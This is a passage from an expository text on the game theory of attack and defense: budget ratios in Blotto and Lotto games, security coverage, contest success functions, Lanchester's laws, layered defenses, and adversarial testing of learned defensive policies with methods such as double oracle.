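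The difference comes entirely from the attacker's budget. If only the defender's budget is hard, the defender can still secure the 50 percent with the pairing trick from Colonel Blotto, which keeps the amount on each target uniformly distributed between 0 and 2Y and the total at exactly 10Y. The defender's guarantee still holds because the check on it used only the chance of losing each target separately. An analyst assessing a tenfold advantage should therefore find out whether the attacker can carry unspent resources over from one attempt to the next.

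If both budgets are hard and the defender has at least 9.5 but less than ten times the attacker's budget, its guaranteed chance of success falls from 100 to 90 percent. It can leave one randomly chosen target weak, as in Colonel Blotto, and the attacker has a one in ten chance of finding that target.

With equal budgets, the average-budget formula overstates the defender's chances. If both budgets are hard and infinitely divisible, the attacker can split its budget over the ten targets at random. The defender then keeps them all only if it chose exactly the same split, which has probability zero. In the earlier game with two targets and two units per player, the defender kept both targets with probability 1/3 only because the attacker had to use whole units and could split them in three ways.

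### Between a sum and a chain

Many defenders need more than a good average across targets but don't need to hold every target. *The Defense of Networked Targets in General Lotto games* (Aghajan, Paarporn and Marden, 2023) treats the targets as nodes of a network in which the defender wants to keep as many links as possible. A link is safe only if the defender holds the nodes at both ends. The paper solves the game for bipartite networks, whose nodes fall into two groups with links only between the groups, and finds that they all have the same payoff. The smallest bipartite network is a single link, which requires the defender to hold two nodes, so a = 2Y/X for every bipartite network. With equal budgets, the defender can therefore keep a quarter of the links on average, regardless of the number of nodes. In other networks the defender can guarantee at least as much.

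Paarporn and Marden describe a defender who only needs one working path through a network, such as a supply route. Suppose there are three separate paths with four nodes each. The defender can pick a path at random and protect its four nodes, while the attacker has to break one node on each path. The same calculation as before gives a = (4/3) × Y/X. With equal budgets, the defender succeeds 37.5 percent of the time, compared with about 4 percent if it needed all twelve nodes.

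When a player's objective is to win a majority of the targets, as in some elections, Paarporn and Marden report that theorists have worked out the optimal policies only for games with three targets.

### When resources differ in effectiveness

Adding up units can also mislead if some of them are useless against some attacks. A company may face malware, attacks that flood its servers, and callers who trick its staff, and a spam filter won't stop a flood. Paarporn, Aghajan and Marden (2025), in *Allocation of Heterogeneous Resources in General Lotto Games*, study a defender with a separate resource for each type of attack, who must win on every type. The budget ratios then add up:

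a = Y₁/X₁ + Y₂/X₂ + ... , with one term for each type.

Suppose the attacker has 10 units of each of three types and the defender has 100, 100 and 10. The defender has seven times as many units in total, but a = 0.1 + 0.1 + 1 = 1.2, and its chance of success is only 42 percent. If the defender split the same total evenly, with 70 units of each type, its chance would be 79 percent. If any defending unit could stop any attacking unit, so that only the totals mattered, the chance would be 93 percent.

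Budgets in money need one more step, because each side chooses what to buy. For each type, take the exchange ratio, which here is the defender's price for a unit divided by the attacker's price. Paarporn and colleagues prove that if r is the sum of these ratios, then

a = r × (attacker's money / defender's money).

The defender secures this by dividing its money among the types in proportion to their exchange ratios. The attacker then gets the same value from every type, so it gains nothing by specialising. In the paper's example, the attacker pays 3, 2 and 1.8 per unit for three types, and the defender pays 0.2 and 0.3 for the second and third. If the defender's price for the first type is 2.2, the ratios are about 0.73, 0.10 and 0.17. They add up to 1, so equal spending gives only an even chance, even though the defender pays little per unit for two of the three types.

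Real defences often overlap. An experienced analyst may be excellent at spotting malware and passable at spotting fraud. In August 2026, Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn published a model in which each defensive resource works to a different degree against each type of attack. A weight w(j, i) gives the effectiveness of one unit of resource j against attack type i, and the defender decides what share s(j, i) of resource j to assign to that type. The effective defence against type i is

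zᵢ = sum over all resources j of w(j, i) × s(j, i) × Xⱼ.

The defender chooses the shares that make a = Y₁/z₁ + Y₂/z₂ + ... as small as possible. It then draws one random number and scales its protection against every type by that number. The attacker puts everything into one randomly chosen type.

For example, suppose the attacker has 3 units of type 1 and 1 unit of type 2. The defender has 4 specialists, who work only against type 1, and 12 generalists. If the generalists work only against type 2, then a = 3/4 + 1/12 and the defender succeeds 58 percent of the time. Now suppose each generalist is also 0.8 times as effective as a specialist against type 1. The defender should then move about half of the generalists to type 1, which raises its chance of success to 75 percent.

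These figures are for an attacker that cannot turn one type of unit into another. If it could, the defender would have to make its effective defence equally strong against both types, and the guarantee would fall slightly, to 74 percent.

Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn prove that the defender can always guarantee the chance that this method gives, and they derive a limit on what any defender could achieve. For two attack types, with one specialist and one generalist resource, they prove that the guarantee equals the limit, so the value is exact. They leave a general proof open but offer numerical evidence for more types. In a randomly generated case with five types, the guarantee and the limit never differed by more than 3 × 10⁻⁸ as the defender's budgets varied.

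But the argument for two types appears to work for any number. The limit depends on the quantity

g = sum over all types i of pᵢ² × zᵢ/Yᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that the attacker chooses type i. The attacker wants g to be small and the defender wants it to be large. If the attacker knew the defender's shares, it would make each pᵢ proportional to Yᵢ/zᵢ, and g would equal 1/a. The limit supposes instead that the attacker chooses first. A standard extension of the minimax theorem makes the order irrelevant, because g is convex in the attacker's probabilities and linear in the defender's shares. The guarantee and the limit then coincide, and no step requires there to be only two types. The numerical agreement for five types is what this argument predicts.

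### One attack on targets of unequal value

The weakest-link formula treats every loss as equally bad. Airports and patrol services usually have targets of very different value, and may expect one attack at a time. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual model for such cases, the Stackelberg security game. It lists Los Angeles airport and the US Federal Air Marshal Service among the users of scheduling systems based on this model. The defender commits to a random policy. The attacker learns the probabilities, but not where the defender's units are on the day, and attacks one target. A single unit there is enough to stop the attack.

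The defender's policy comes down to its coverage, which is the probability cᵢ that target i has a unit. If a successful attack there costs Lᵢ, the expected loss from attacking it is (1 − cᵢ) × Lᵢ. To keep this at or below v, the defender needs

cᵢ ≥ 1 − v/Lᵢ,

and a target with a loss of v or less needs no coverage at all. The attacker can choose any target, so the condition has to hold for each of them. The number of units needed is therefore

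X(v) = sum over all targets of max(0, 1 − v/Lᵢ).

If three targets carry losses of 10, 6 and 4, the defender needs coverage of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.25 to hold the expected loss to 3, a total of 1.45 units. Setting total coverage equal to the budget gives the lowest expected loss, v, that the defender can guarantee. With one unit, 3 − v × (1/10 + 1/6 + 1/4) = 1, so v is about 3.87. The defender should place the unit at the most valuable target 61 percent of the time, at the second 35 percent and at the third 3 percent.

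| Units | Worst loss with the best fixed placement | Worst expected loss with random coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 6 | 3.87 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.94 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

A defender can average 1.45 patrols by sending out two patrols 45 percent of the time and one patrol otherwise. To protect each target with the right probability, the defender lays the three probabilities end to end on a line, so that the first target occupies 0 to 0.7, the second 0.7 to 1.2 and the third 1.2 to 1.45. It draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and protects the targets at the points U and U + 1. If U is 0.1, patrols go to the first and second targets. If U is 0.8, one patrol goes to the second target and the other stays at base. The same method works for any coverage and never needs more patrols than the total coverage rounded up.

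Researchers disagree about how much the attacker sees. Arce and colleagues object to models in which the attacker can respond to the defender's actual allocation, since most defenders can hide their resources or move them at random. Coverage is consistent with this objection because the day's allocation stays secret. Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott (2025), in *Analytical Stackelberg Resource Allocation in Sequential Attacker–Defender Games*, warn that noisy observation or partial commitment can undermine the distinction between moving first and moving at the same time. Noise does not affect the limit v, which holds whichever target the attacker picks. Partial commitment is more serious, because guards who depart from the planned probabilities may leave some target below its required coverage.

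A defender who knows what the attacker wants can sometimes do better than v. In an example from Gan and colleagues, one guard protects two targets, A and B, which matter equally to the defender, but the attacker values A three times as highly as B. Under the coverage formula, the guard spends half the time at each target, and the expected loss is 1/2. If the guard instead spends just under three quarters of the time at A, the attacker still prefers A, and the expected loss falls to slightly above 1/4.

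The defender can lose this advantage if it has to learn the attacker's preferences from past attacks. An attacker who behaves as if it valued A and B equally will lead the defender back to equal coverage. Gan and colleagues prove that, against a defender who takes such behaviour at face value, one of the attacker's best deceptions is always to make the defender choose its max-min coverage. The defender could have calculated that coverage without learning anything, so it is prudent to plan with v.

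The formula is harder to apply when some targets take more resources to protect than others. *Mixed Strategies for Security Games with General Defending Requirements* (Bai, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with four units and three targets. Two targets have a loss of 2 and need three units each, and the third has a loss of 1 and needs one unit. The defender's minimum expected loss is 1, because four units cannot protect both of the larger targets at once, so at least one of them is protected at most half the time. Multiplying each target's coverage by the units it requires gives a minimum of 0.75, which is too low.

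The figure of 0.75 would be correct if the budget of four units only had to hold on average. For a hard budget, Bai and colleagues prove that finding the exact minimum is computationally hard in general, but that it always lies between the formula's result for the full budget and its result for the budget minus the largest single requirement. In this small example the bounds are 0.75 and 1.67, too far apart to be much help. With hundreds of units and a largest requirement of three, they would usually be close together.

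### From two raw budgets to a comparison

1. Write down what counts as success for the defender, and how many targets or types of attack that involves.
2. Convert both budgets into the same units. Multiply the attacker's budget by the exchange ratio, or use separate budgets and effectiveness weights if there are several types of attack.
3. If the attacker makes one attack and a single unit stops it, use the coverage formula. An attacker who can hit k targets at once can cause an expected loss of at most k × v.
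4. Otherwise, find a in the table below. The guarantee is 1 − a/2 if a is at most 1, and 1/(2a) if it is larger.
5. Check whether the attacker's budget is hard. If it is, and everything must hold, a defender with at least nY can be certain of success, provided that it wins ties. With less than that, the formula for average budgets can err in either direction.

| What the defender wants | a |
|---|---|
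| A high average share of the total value | Y/X |
| Every one of n targets | nY/X |
| Success against every type of attack | Y₁/z₁ + Y₂/z₂ + ... |
| As many links as possible in a bipartite network | 2Y/X |
| One of k separate paths with m nodes each | (m/k) × Y/X |

Suppose a company spends $600,000 to protect six systems against an attacker with $50,000. A breach of any system would be ruinous, and cancelling a dollar of attack costs $1.50. Cancelling the attacker's full budget would therefore cost $75,000, so a = 6 × 75,000/600,000 = 0.75, and the company has a 62.5 percent chance of keeping all six systems. If the company could tolerate some losses and a dollar cancelled a dollar, its twelve-to-one budget advantage would guarantee 96 percent of the value on average. If the attacker can never spend more than $50,000 in one attempt, $450,000 is enough to make all six systems safe.

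## Why the larger budget usually wins, and when it does not

Most of the formulas so far assume that the side with more units on a target always takes it, but in many real contests a small attack sometimes gets past a large defence. The value of a small budget advantage therefore depends on how sharply the odds of winning a target change with the number of units each side places there.

### How sharply the odds respond

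Economists describe a single contest with a success function, which gives each side's chance of winning for any pair of budgets. The best-known family takes its name from the economist Gordon Tullock. If the defender spends X and the attacker spends Y, the defender wins with probability

X^r / (X^r + Y^r).

The exponent r in the Tullock function sets how strongly the odds favour the side that commits more. At r = 1, each unit works like a raffle ticket. Chowdhury, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2011) call this the lottery rule in *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games*. As r grows, the function approaches what they call the auction rule, under which the larger amount always wins.

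| r | Chance of winning with 10 percent more than the opponent | Budget needed for a 90 percent chance, as a multiple of the opponent's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 9 |
| 2 | 55% | 3 |
| 10 | 72% | 1.25 |
| 50 | 99% | 1.04 |

A 10 percent advantage gives only slightly better than even odds at r = 1, but makes winning nearly certain at r = 50. For any finite r, though, the poorer side keeps some chance as long as it spends something, so no budget guarantees the defender a win. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest the auction rule for conflicts in which chance plays little part and the lottery rule for those in which it plays a large part.

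Even the lottery rule can heavily favour the richer side if the result depends on many contests. Suppose two sides fight 1,001 independent contests, one side spends 10 percent more than the other in each, and whoever wins most of them wins overall. The richer side has a 52 percent chance of winning each contest but about a 93 percent chance of winning overall, because the luck mostly averages out.

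### When losses compound

A small lead can also grow during a fight, if every loss leaves a side less able to inflict losses in return. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, put this into equations during the First World War. Let X and Y be the numbers of soldiers still fighting, and suppose that every soldier can fire at any enemy. Each side then loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the number of its enemies:

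dX/dt = −βY and dY/dt = −αX.

Here α is the rate at which one soldier on the first side puts enemies out of action, and β is the same rate for the second side. Multiplying the first equation by αX and the second by βY makes both right-hand sides equal to −αβXY. It follows that αX × dX/dt = βY × dY/dt, so the quantity

αX² − βY²

stays constant throughout the battle. This is Lanchester's square law. The first side wins if the quantity is positive, and numbers count for more than individual effectiveness because only the numbers are squared.

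If soldiers on both sides are equally effective, a force of 1,100 that destroys a force of 1,000 loses 642 soldiers and has √(1,100² − 1,000²) = 458 left.

The linear law applies when soldiers can only fight one against one, as in a narrow pass. Extra soldiers wait behind the front and contribute nothing until they replace someone who falls. If the two sides are equally effective, they lose soldiers at the same rate, so the difference X − Y stays constant.

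| Smaller force | Larger force, square law | Ratio | Larger force, linear law | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 1.10 | 1,100 | 1.10 |
| 750 | 879 | 1.17 | 850 | 1.13 |
| 500 | 678 | 1.36 | 600 | 1.20 |
| 250 | 522 | 2.09 | 350 | 1.40 |
| 0 | 458 | | 100 | |

If both sides' soldiers are equally effective, the larger force wins under both laws, but it loses far fewer soldiers under the square law. The square law also makes it harder for the smaller side to make up for numbers with quality. A side outnumbered two to one needs soldiers four times as effective to match its opponent under the square law, and twice as effective under the linear law.

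The square law holds only if every soldier is within range of every enemy, soldiers switch to a new target as soon as the old one falls, and the losing side fights to the end without reinforcements. Both laws also ignore chance, which matters in small battles.

Under the square law, the smaller force can even win if the larger one cannot bring all its soldiers together. Suppose the 1,100 arrive in two groups of 550, one after the other. The 1,000 beat the first group and have 835 soldiers left, then beat the second and have 628 left. Under the linear law, splitting up makes no difference, and the larger force still ends with 100 survivors.

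Many security contests are closer to the linear law. In the alert queue, one inspection cancels one alert, and a false alarm doesn't permanently remove an analyst. An attacker who starts with a 10 percent surplus is therefore left with only that surplus. The square law would fit better if a successful attack disabled part of the defence, for example by taking over the monitoring system.

### Raising both budgets together

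None of these rules depends on the absolute size of the budgets. If both sides double their spending, the Tullock odds, the fraction of an army that survives and the General Lotto guarantee all stay the same. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that many real conflicts behave differently. In their models, growth in both budgets first helps the attacker and later the defender.

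One model describes an invasion across a front with ten points. At most one unit of force fits usefully at any point, and the attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength there to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its force evenly. The attacker puts one unit at each of as many points as it can. If each side has one unit in total, the attacker meets 0.1 units of defence, which destroy 0.2 units of the attacking force, and the other 0.8 break through. With two or three units each, 1.2 break through. With four each, 0.8 do. With five each, none do, because the defender has half a unit at every point and the attacker cannot fit more than one unit at any of them.

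Their other model concerns zero days, which are software vulnerabilities that an attacker has found and the defender has not. A system contains N vulnerabilities, and each side finds a random selection of them, independently of the other. If the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, the attacker is left with an average of

A × (N − D)/N

that the defender doesn't know about. With 100 vulnerabilities and equal effort, this number rises to 25 when each side finds half of them, and falls to zero when the defender finds them all.

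Scale matters in these models because the front's ten points have limited capacity and the software has a limited number of flaws, and these limits stay fixed as the budgets grow. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the later stage defensive saturation, since the defender eventually covers every place where an attack could succeed. In General Lotto, by contrast, a side can always put more on a battlefield, so no budget can fill it.

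The zero-day model assumes that each unit of effort finds a new vulnerability until none remain. Searches more often turn up the easy flaws again and again. If each unit of effort instead finds one of the 100 vulnerabilities at random, including ones the same side already knows, the defender approaches saturation much more slowly:

| Effort by each side | Zero days left to the attacker, every find new | Zero days left to the attacker, repeated finds possible |
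|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 8.6 |
| 50 | 25 | 23.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 23.2 |
| 300 | 0 | 4.7 |

The rise and fall still occur after this change, as Garfinkel and Dafoe also found when they allowed for diminishing returns, but the outcome is no longer certain. With repeated finds, the attacker's average falls below one only when each side spends about 460 units. If a single zero day is enough for the defender to lose everything, both budgets could therefore have to grow very large before scale helps the defender.

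The model also assumes that nobody adds new vulnerabilities. A defender whose programmers introduce flaws faster than it finds them never reaches saturation. By contrast, the assumption that the two sides search independently understates the defender's chances. If both sides use similar tools, they tend to find the same flaws, and the attacker has fewer left to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that automated discovery could increase this overlap, so its short-term effect on the balance between attack and defence is unclear.

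For missile defence, they expect growth in both budgets to favour the attacker at every scale. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at every incoming missile, and each interceptor hits with probability 0.8. Each missile then gets through 4 percent of the time. Ten missiles against 20 interceptors produce 0.4 hits on the ship on average, while 100 against 200 produce four, so the ship is much worse off even though the ratio is the same. Saturating the space around the ship would take so many interceptors that they would get in each other's way.

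### Many attempts against many layers

Attackers can also use a larger budget to try more often. In a paper for the 2026 Workshop on the Economics of Information Security, Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, asks what would happen if AI made attacks both numerous and different from one another. A target has n layers of defence, each layer fails against a given attempt with probability p, and a breach requires all of them to fail at once. The chance of at least one breach in N independent attempts is

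L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N.

With weak layers that each fail 43 percent of the time, ten layers keep the risk at about one in a thousand against five attempts. Each further layer lets the defence face 1/0.43, or about 2.3, times as many attempts at the same risk, so 25 layers can face about 1.5 million. The defender's spending on layers only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of attempts, so a defender with a much smaller budget than the attacker could hold out.

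This depends on the layers failing independently. Suppose one attempt in a million bypasses every layer, for example with a stolen administrator password. Then an attacker who makes 1.5 million attempts has a more than three-quarters chance of succeeding at least once, however many layers there are.

Lohn also drops the assumption that attackers start afresh each time. If an attacker remembers how it got past a layer and that layer stays broken, it can defeat the layers one by one. The average number of failed attempts before a breach is then only

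n × (1 − p)/p.

An attacker who learns needs an average of 33 attempts to breach the 25 weak layers, compared with about 1.5 billion without learning. With learning, the number of attempts needed grows only in proportion to the number of layers, and the defence has to rely on catching the attacker and repairing the damage before the last layer is breached.

Suppose a defence has n layers, each attempt on a layer succeeds with probability p, and the defender detects each attempt with probability d. An attacker then stays hidden throughout with probability (1 − d)^(n(1 − p)/p). Lohn's example has 100,000 separate attackers, 15 layers that each take 20 attempts to break on average, and a detection rate of 5 percent. The chance that at least one attacker gets through is just under 5 percent. Doubling the detection rate cuts that chance to about one in a hundred million.

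The same sensitivity can hurt the defender. If the detection rate is 2.5 percent instead of 5, about 70 of the 100,000 attackers get through. Few organisations know their detection rate against new attacks to within a factor of two. The calculation also assumes that attackers don't share what they learn and that one detection lets the defender repair every broken layer.

### What the poorer side can do

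Having several battlefields helps the poorer side most when a small lead on a battlefield is usually enough to win it. Under the auction rule with hard budgets, a side with 120 units against 200 always loses on a single battlefield, but on eight equal battlefields it can take 30 percent of the value on average, by the b/2 formula. Under the lottery rule, both sides should spread their budgets evenly, and the poorer side gets 120/320 = 37.5 percent with either one battlefield or eight. If the poorer side is an attacker who needs to win only one of the eight, its chance of success under the auction rule is about 90 percent, by the weakest-link formula for average budgets.

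Hiding the size of a budget helps only modestly. *A General Lotto game with asymmetric budget uncertainty* (Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues, 2021) solves a game in which one side's budget is either high or low and the opponent knows only the odds. Suppose the opponent has 100 units for ten equal battlefields, and the hidden budget is 150 or 50 with equal probability. If the opponent knew which it was, the other side would get 66.7 percent of the value with 150 units and 25 percent with 50, an average of 45.8 percent. Secrecy raises the average to 50 percent.

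To reach this figure, the side bids between 10 and 20 units on every battlefield when rich and between 0 and 10 when poor, with all amounts in the range equally likely. The opponent sees what looks like a single uniform bid between 0 and 20, as if from a budget of 100, and bids the same way. The side then gets 75 percent when rich and still only 25 percent when poor, so all of the gain comes when it is secretly rich.

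A known, steady budget of 100 would also have earned 50 percent. Paarporn and colleagues prove that a random hidden budget never does better than a known budget equal to its average, and it can do much worse. Against an opponent with 100 units, a steady 200 earns 75 percent, whereas an even chance of 400 or nothing earns about 44 percent. They also report that when both sides pay for each unit they use, a commander can gain up to fourfold by randomising how many resources to give two subordinates. When the budgets are fixed, the gain is zero.

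Moving second is worth far more. In *Reinforcement Strategies in General Lotto Games*, Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues compare resources that a player places openly in advance with resources it allocates secretly at the time of the conflict. Suppose a defender openly places P units in proportion to the battlefields' values. An attacker with Y units, fewer than P, can bid slightly more than the defender on whichever battlefields it wants. It needs the same number of units per unit of value on every battlefield, so it wins a share Y/P of the total value, twice what it would win if the defender's allocation were secret. An attacker with half the defender's budget wins half the value, and one with an equal budget wins all of it.

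Against an attacker with 100 units, the defender needs the following budgets:

| Share the defender wants to keep | Units needed if allocated secretly | Units needed if placed openly in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50 | 133 |
| 50% | 100 | 200 |
| 75% | 200 | 400 |

Open placement can still be worthwhile if it is cheap. Suppose units placed openly in advance cost half as much as secret ones, and the defender can afford 100 secret units or 200 open ones. Buying only one kind lets the defender keep half the value. If the defender instead spends two thirds of the money on open units and the rest on secret ones, they keep 62.5 percent, because the attacker has to beat the visible defences and also guess at the hidden ones.

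All of these games assume that unspent resources are worthless. In Chowdhury and Topolyan (2025), *The attack-and-defense conflict with the gun-and-butter dilemma*, each side can instead keep part of its endowment for consumption. The Tullock function with r = 1 decides the conflict, and an attacker who wins also takes whatever the defender kept. In one of their cases, the attacker starts with one and a half times the defender's endowment. If those endowments are 150 and 100, the attacker's best spending works out at about 17 units and the defender's at about 28, so the richer attacker wins only 38 percent of the time. The attacker can enjoy its own savings whether it wins or loses, but the defender keeps its savings only by winning, and so has more reason to fight. (These figures satisfy the paper's conditions for an equilibrium. Its printed formula for the attacker's spending gives 31 units,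 which does not.)

A sufficiently poor attacker commits everything it has, so comparing total wealth can mislead in either direction. An analyst should ask how much each side is willing to spend on this conflict.

### Contests between people in the laboratory

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the effect of steepness on 128 students at Purdue University. In each round, one player divided 200 tokens among eight boxes and the other divided 120, in steps of half a token. Everyone played 15 rounds under the auction rule and 15 under the lottery rule, always in the same role. In half the sessions, players met a randomly chosen opponent each round, and in the other half they kept the same opponent throughout.

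| Rule | Predicted share for the richer player | Observed | Predicted share for the poorer player | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | 70% | 71% | 30% | 29% |
| Lottery | 62.5% | 64% | 37.5% | 36% |

The richer players did better under the steeper rule, as the theory predicts, and the observed shares did not differ significantly from the predicted ones. Under the auction rule, the poorer players often left some boxes empty and competed for the rest, while the richer ones usually put something in every box. Hardly anyone put more than 50 tokens in a box, the highest bid in the equilibrium.

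Individual players were much more predictable than the theory recommends. Under the auction rule, richer players who met changing opponents left the amount in a box unchanged from one round to the next 52 percent of the time. With a fixed opponent, who could notice the habit, this fell to about 18 percent. The poorer players' rate fell from 36 to 24 percent. Players who met changing opponents also tended to keep more tokens in a box they had just won, but those with fixed opponents did not.

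These habits could have led to large losses. If a richer player put 25 tokens in every box, round after round, an opponent could put 25.5 in each of four boxes and win half the value instead of 30 percent. The average results stayed close to the predictions because few opponents were in a position to exploit these habits.

Under the lottery rule, each player's best policy is to put the same amount in every box, which is 25 tokens for the richer player and 15 for the poorer. Fewer than half of the choices matched these amounts, and the proportion hardly changed between the first five rounds and the last five.

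In the weakest-link experiment by Kovenock and colleagues, attackers often concentrated on one target whether or not the theory called for it. According to the 2010 version of the paper, they did so more than 80 percent of the time under the auction rule and almost 45 percent of the time under the lottery rule. The experiment varied how much the attacker valued winning but did not test unequal budgets. In the 2018 version, attackers who valued winning more spent more and won more often, as both models predict.

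Defenders may also spend more than the theory predicts. Chowdhury and Topolyan describe a 2018 experiment in which the defender owned the prize at the start. The defenders spent more than the attackers, and the experimenters attributed this to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain.

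## Testing a learned defence against what its budget allows

The students in the Blotto experiment were rarely punished for predictable habits because few opponents could exploit them. A learned defence, meaning a policy that comes from training rather than a proof, can have a good record for the same reason. A fair test has to include an opponent able to exploit the policy's weaknesses. It also has to compare the damage with the guaranteed value, to separate losses caused by the policy from those the budgets make unavoidable.

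### The procedure

1. State the standard, both budgets and the permitted moves, and calculate the guaranteed value. If the exact calculation is too large, find limits on it. A defender policy with a proven guarantee gives a lower limit, and an attacker policy that provably holds every defender to some result gives an upper one.
2. Freeze the defender, so that its policy stops changing.
3. Train attackers against it at several budgets, some too small to defeat the best possible defence and some large enough.
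4. For each budget, report the shortfall, which is the guaranteed value minus the defender's result against the most damaging attacker.
5. Add the successful attackers to the defender's training.
6. Repeat from step 2, and keep some attackers out of the training altogether for a final test.

Freezing the defender simplifies the attacker's task, because the attacker can treat a fixed opponent as part of its environment. But if the defender will keep learning in use, freezing it hides how an attacker could exploit that learning. Arslantas, Donmez and colleagues (2025), in *Omniscient Attacker in Stochastic Security Games with Interdependent Nodes*, simulated an attacker that knows the defender's learning rule and sees every move, so it can work out the defender's current beliefs and steer them. In a network of three machines, it earned more than both an attacker that used the same simple learning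 rule as the defender and one that knew the defender's beliefs but always took the best immediate reward. Testers should leave such a defender's learning switched on, because the learning rule is part of its policy.

### Why a failed attack proves little

In the notation of the minimax theorem, with V for the guaranteed value, the exploitability of defender policy p is

V − min over q of u(p, q).

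A trained attacker follows one particular policy q, so its result can't be lower than the minimum. The shortfall in step 4 is therefore a lower bound on exploitability, and a better attacker may produce a larger shortfall. If only a lower limit on V is available, subtracting the attacker's result from that limit still gives a valid lower bound.

In the two-target game, the defender with probabilities of 40, 20 and 40 percent has an exploitability of about 0.13. If the attacker's training gets stuck on sending both units to A, this defender holds 1.4 targets on average. That is more than the guaranteed 4/3, so the measured shortfall is −0.07.

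The negative number means that the defender did better than its guaranteed value. No policy can do that against a best response, so the attacker has not found one. A second check is to compare attackers with different budgets. An attacker with a larger budget can copy any attack that a smaller budget allows, so if it does less damage, it was not trained well enough.

Testers can also vary how they search for weaknesses. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) contrasts methods that train an attacker, which are resource-intensive, with MADRID, which needs no training and searches directly for game situations where a policy blunders.

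### The double-oracle method

Adding one successful attacker at a time can leave a defender going round in circles, fixing one weakness and reopening another. The double-oracle method avoids this by keeping every policy that either side has used. Each side has a pool of policies, and each round has three steps:

1. Fill in a table of payoffs for every pairing of a defender policy and an attacker policy from the pools.
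2. Solve this restricted game, which gives each side a mixture of the policies in its pool.
3. Find each side's best response to the other's mixture, out of all possible policies, and add it to the pool if it improves on the mixture.

The method stops when neither side can improve. In the game with two targets, if both pools start with "both on A", it runs as follows:

| Round | Defender's pool | Attacker's pool | Value of the restricted game | What the defender's mixture really guarantees | Policy added |
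|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both on A | Both on A | 2 | 1 | Attacker: both on B |
| 2 | Both on A | Both on A, both on B | 1 | 1 | Defender: both on B |
| 3 | Both on A, both on B | Both on A, both on B | 3/2 | 1 | Attacker: one on each |
| 4 | Both on A, both on B | All three | 1 | 1 | Defender: one on each |
| 5 | All three | All three | 4/3 | 4/3 | None |

In round 3, the defender tosses a coin to choose between A and B and seems to hold 3/2 targets, more than any policy can guarantee. The number is this high only because the attacker's pool doesn't yet include the attack that beats this strategy.

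If the best responses are exact, each round also gives a lower and an upper bound on V. V is at least what the defender earns by playing its mixture against the attacker's best response, and at most what the defender earns by playing its best response against the attacker's mixture. The bounds are 1 and 3/2 in round 3, and they meet in round 5, which proves that the defender's mixture is optimal. The method must end in any finite game because there are only finitely many unmixed policies to add.

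When a game is too large to compute exact best responses, researchers train approximate ones by reinforcement learning, a method called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). Its limits on V are no longer reliable, because a poorly trained attacker makes the defender's mixture look safer than it is. If training had missed "one on each" in round 3, the method would have stopped there and reported a guarantee of 3/2. Shah and colleagues' retrained cyber-alert defender may also look safer than it is, for the same reason.

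### Exploitability from a partly measured table

Filling in the payoff table can take more computation than the training. In cybersecurity, researchers usually get each payoff by running a network simulator many times, and 50 policies on each side need 2,500 payoffs. In *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (September 2026), Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik measure only some of the payoffs, predict the rest with a learned model, and prove limits on how much the errors can matter.

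An older bound puts the most that either side could gain by switching policies at twice the largest error anywhere in the table. The new bound follows from asking how a switch could be profitable at all. The two mixtures are in equilibrium according to the estimated payoffs, so no switch looks profitable. A defender can gain by switching to another policy in the pool only if the estimates understate that policy's payoff or overstate the payoff of the current mixture. Both errors count only against policies that the attacker's mixture uses, and in proportion to how often it uses them:

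gain from switching ≤ average error for the new policy + average error for the current mixture,

where both averages are weighted by the attacker's mixture. Suppose payoffs run from 0 to 1, and all the errors, of up to 0.3, concern one attacker policy. The older bound is 0.6. If the attacker uses that policy a tenth of the time, the new bound on the defender's gain is 0.06, and if the attacker never uses it, the bound is zero.

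Some payoffs therefore don't need measuring. The essential ones pair every defender policy with each policy in the attacker's mixture, and every attacker policy with each policy in the defender's mixture. If the pools contain n_D and n_A policies and the mixtures use s_D and s_A of them, the number of essential payoffs is

n_D × s_A + n_A × s_D − s_D × s_A.

When each side has 21 policies and mixes two of them, 80 of the 441 payoffs are essential. In a small Colonel Blotto game with five soldiers and three fields, each side also has 21 policies but mixes 12 of them, so 360 of the 441 payoffs are essential. The saving is therefore small in games where a defender has to randomise widely.

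When some of the payoffs they need are missing, Lanier and colleagues assume that each one is the highest possible, which still gives a valid bound on how much a player could gain by switching policies. Suppose the highest possible payoff is 1, the attacker's mixture uses two policies equally often, and the defender's mixture earns 0.6 against it. Another defender policy earns 0.4 against one of the attacker's policies and has not been measured against the other. If it earned 1 there, its average would be 0.7, so the defender can gain at most 0.1 by switching to it. The full formula also adds an allowance for noise in the simulations. The bound requires measurements for every pairing of policies that the two mixtures use.

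In tests on synthetic games, the sharpest form of the new bound was on average a quarter the size of the older one and held in all 240 runs. This form needs the true payoffs, so it can check the theory but can't certify a real defence, whereas the bound that assumes the highest payoffs can. On the Blotto game, the method used about a third of the simulations that a full table would need. After twelve rounds, one side could still gain up to 8 percent of the payoff range by switching strategies, compared with 4.5 percent with the full table and 29 percent when the researchers picked at random which payoffs to measure.

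In a zero-sum game, the defender's shortfall from the guaranteed value is at most the sum of what the two sides could gain by switching policies. Wang, Satish and colleagues (2026) call this sum the Nash gap in *DiffNash*, and note that calculating it requires exact best responses, which are infeasible to compute in large games with continuous choices. The bounds from partial tables cover only switches to policies already in the pools, so they limit the loss from poor measurement but not the loss from an attack that nobody has trained.

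### Four possible results

A test result means different things depending on whether the standard is achievable.

| | The policy held in the test | The policy failed in the test |
|---|---|---|
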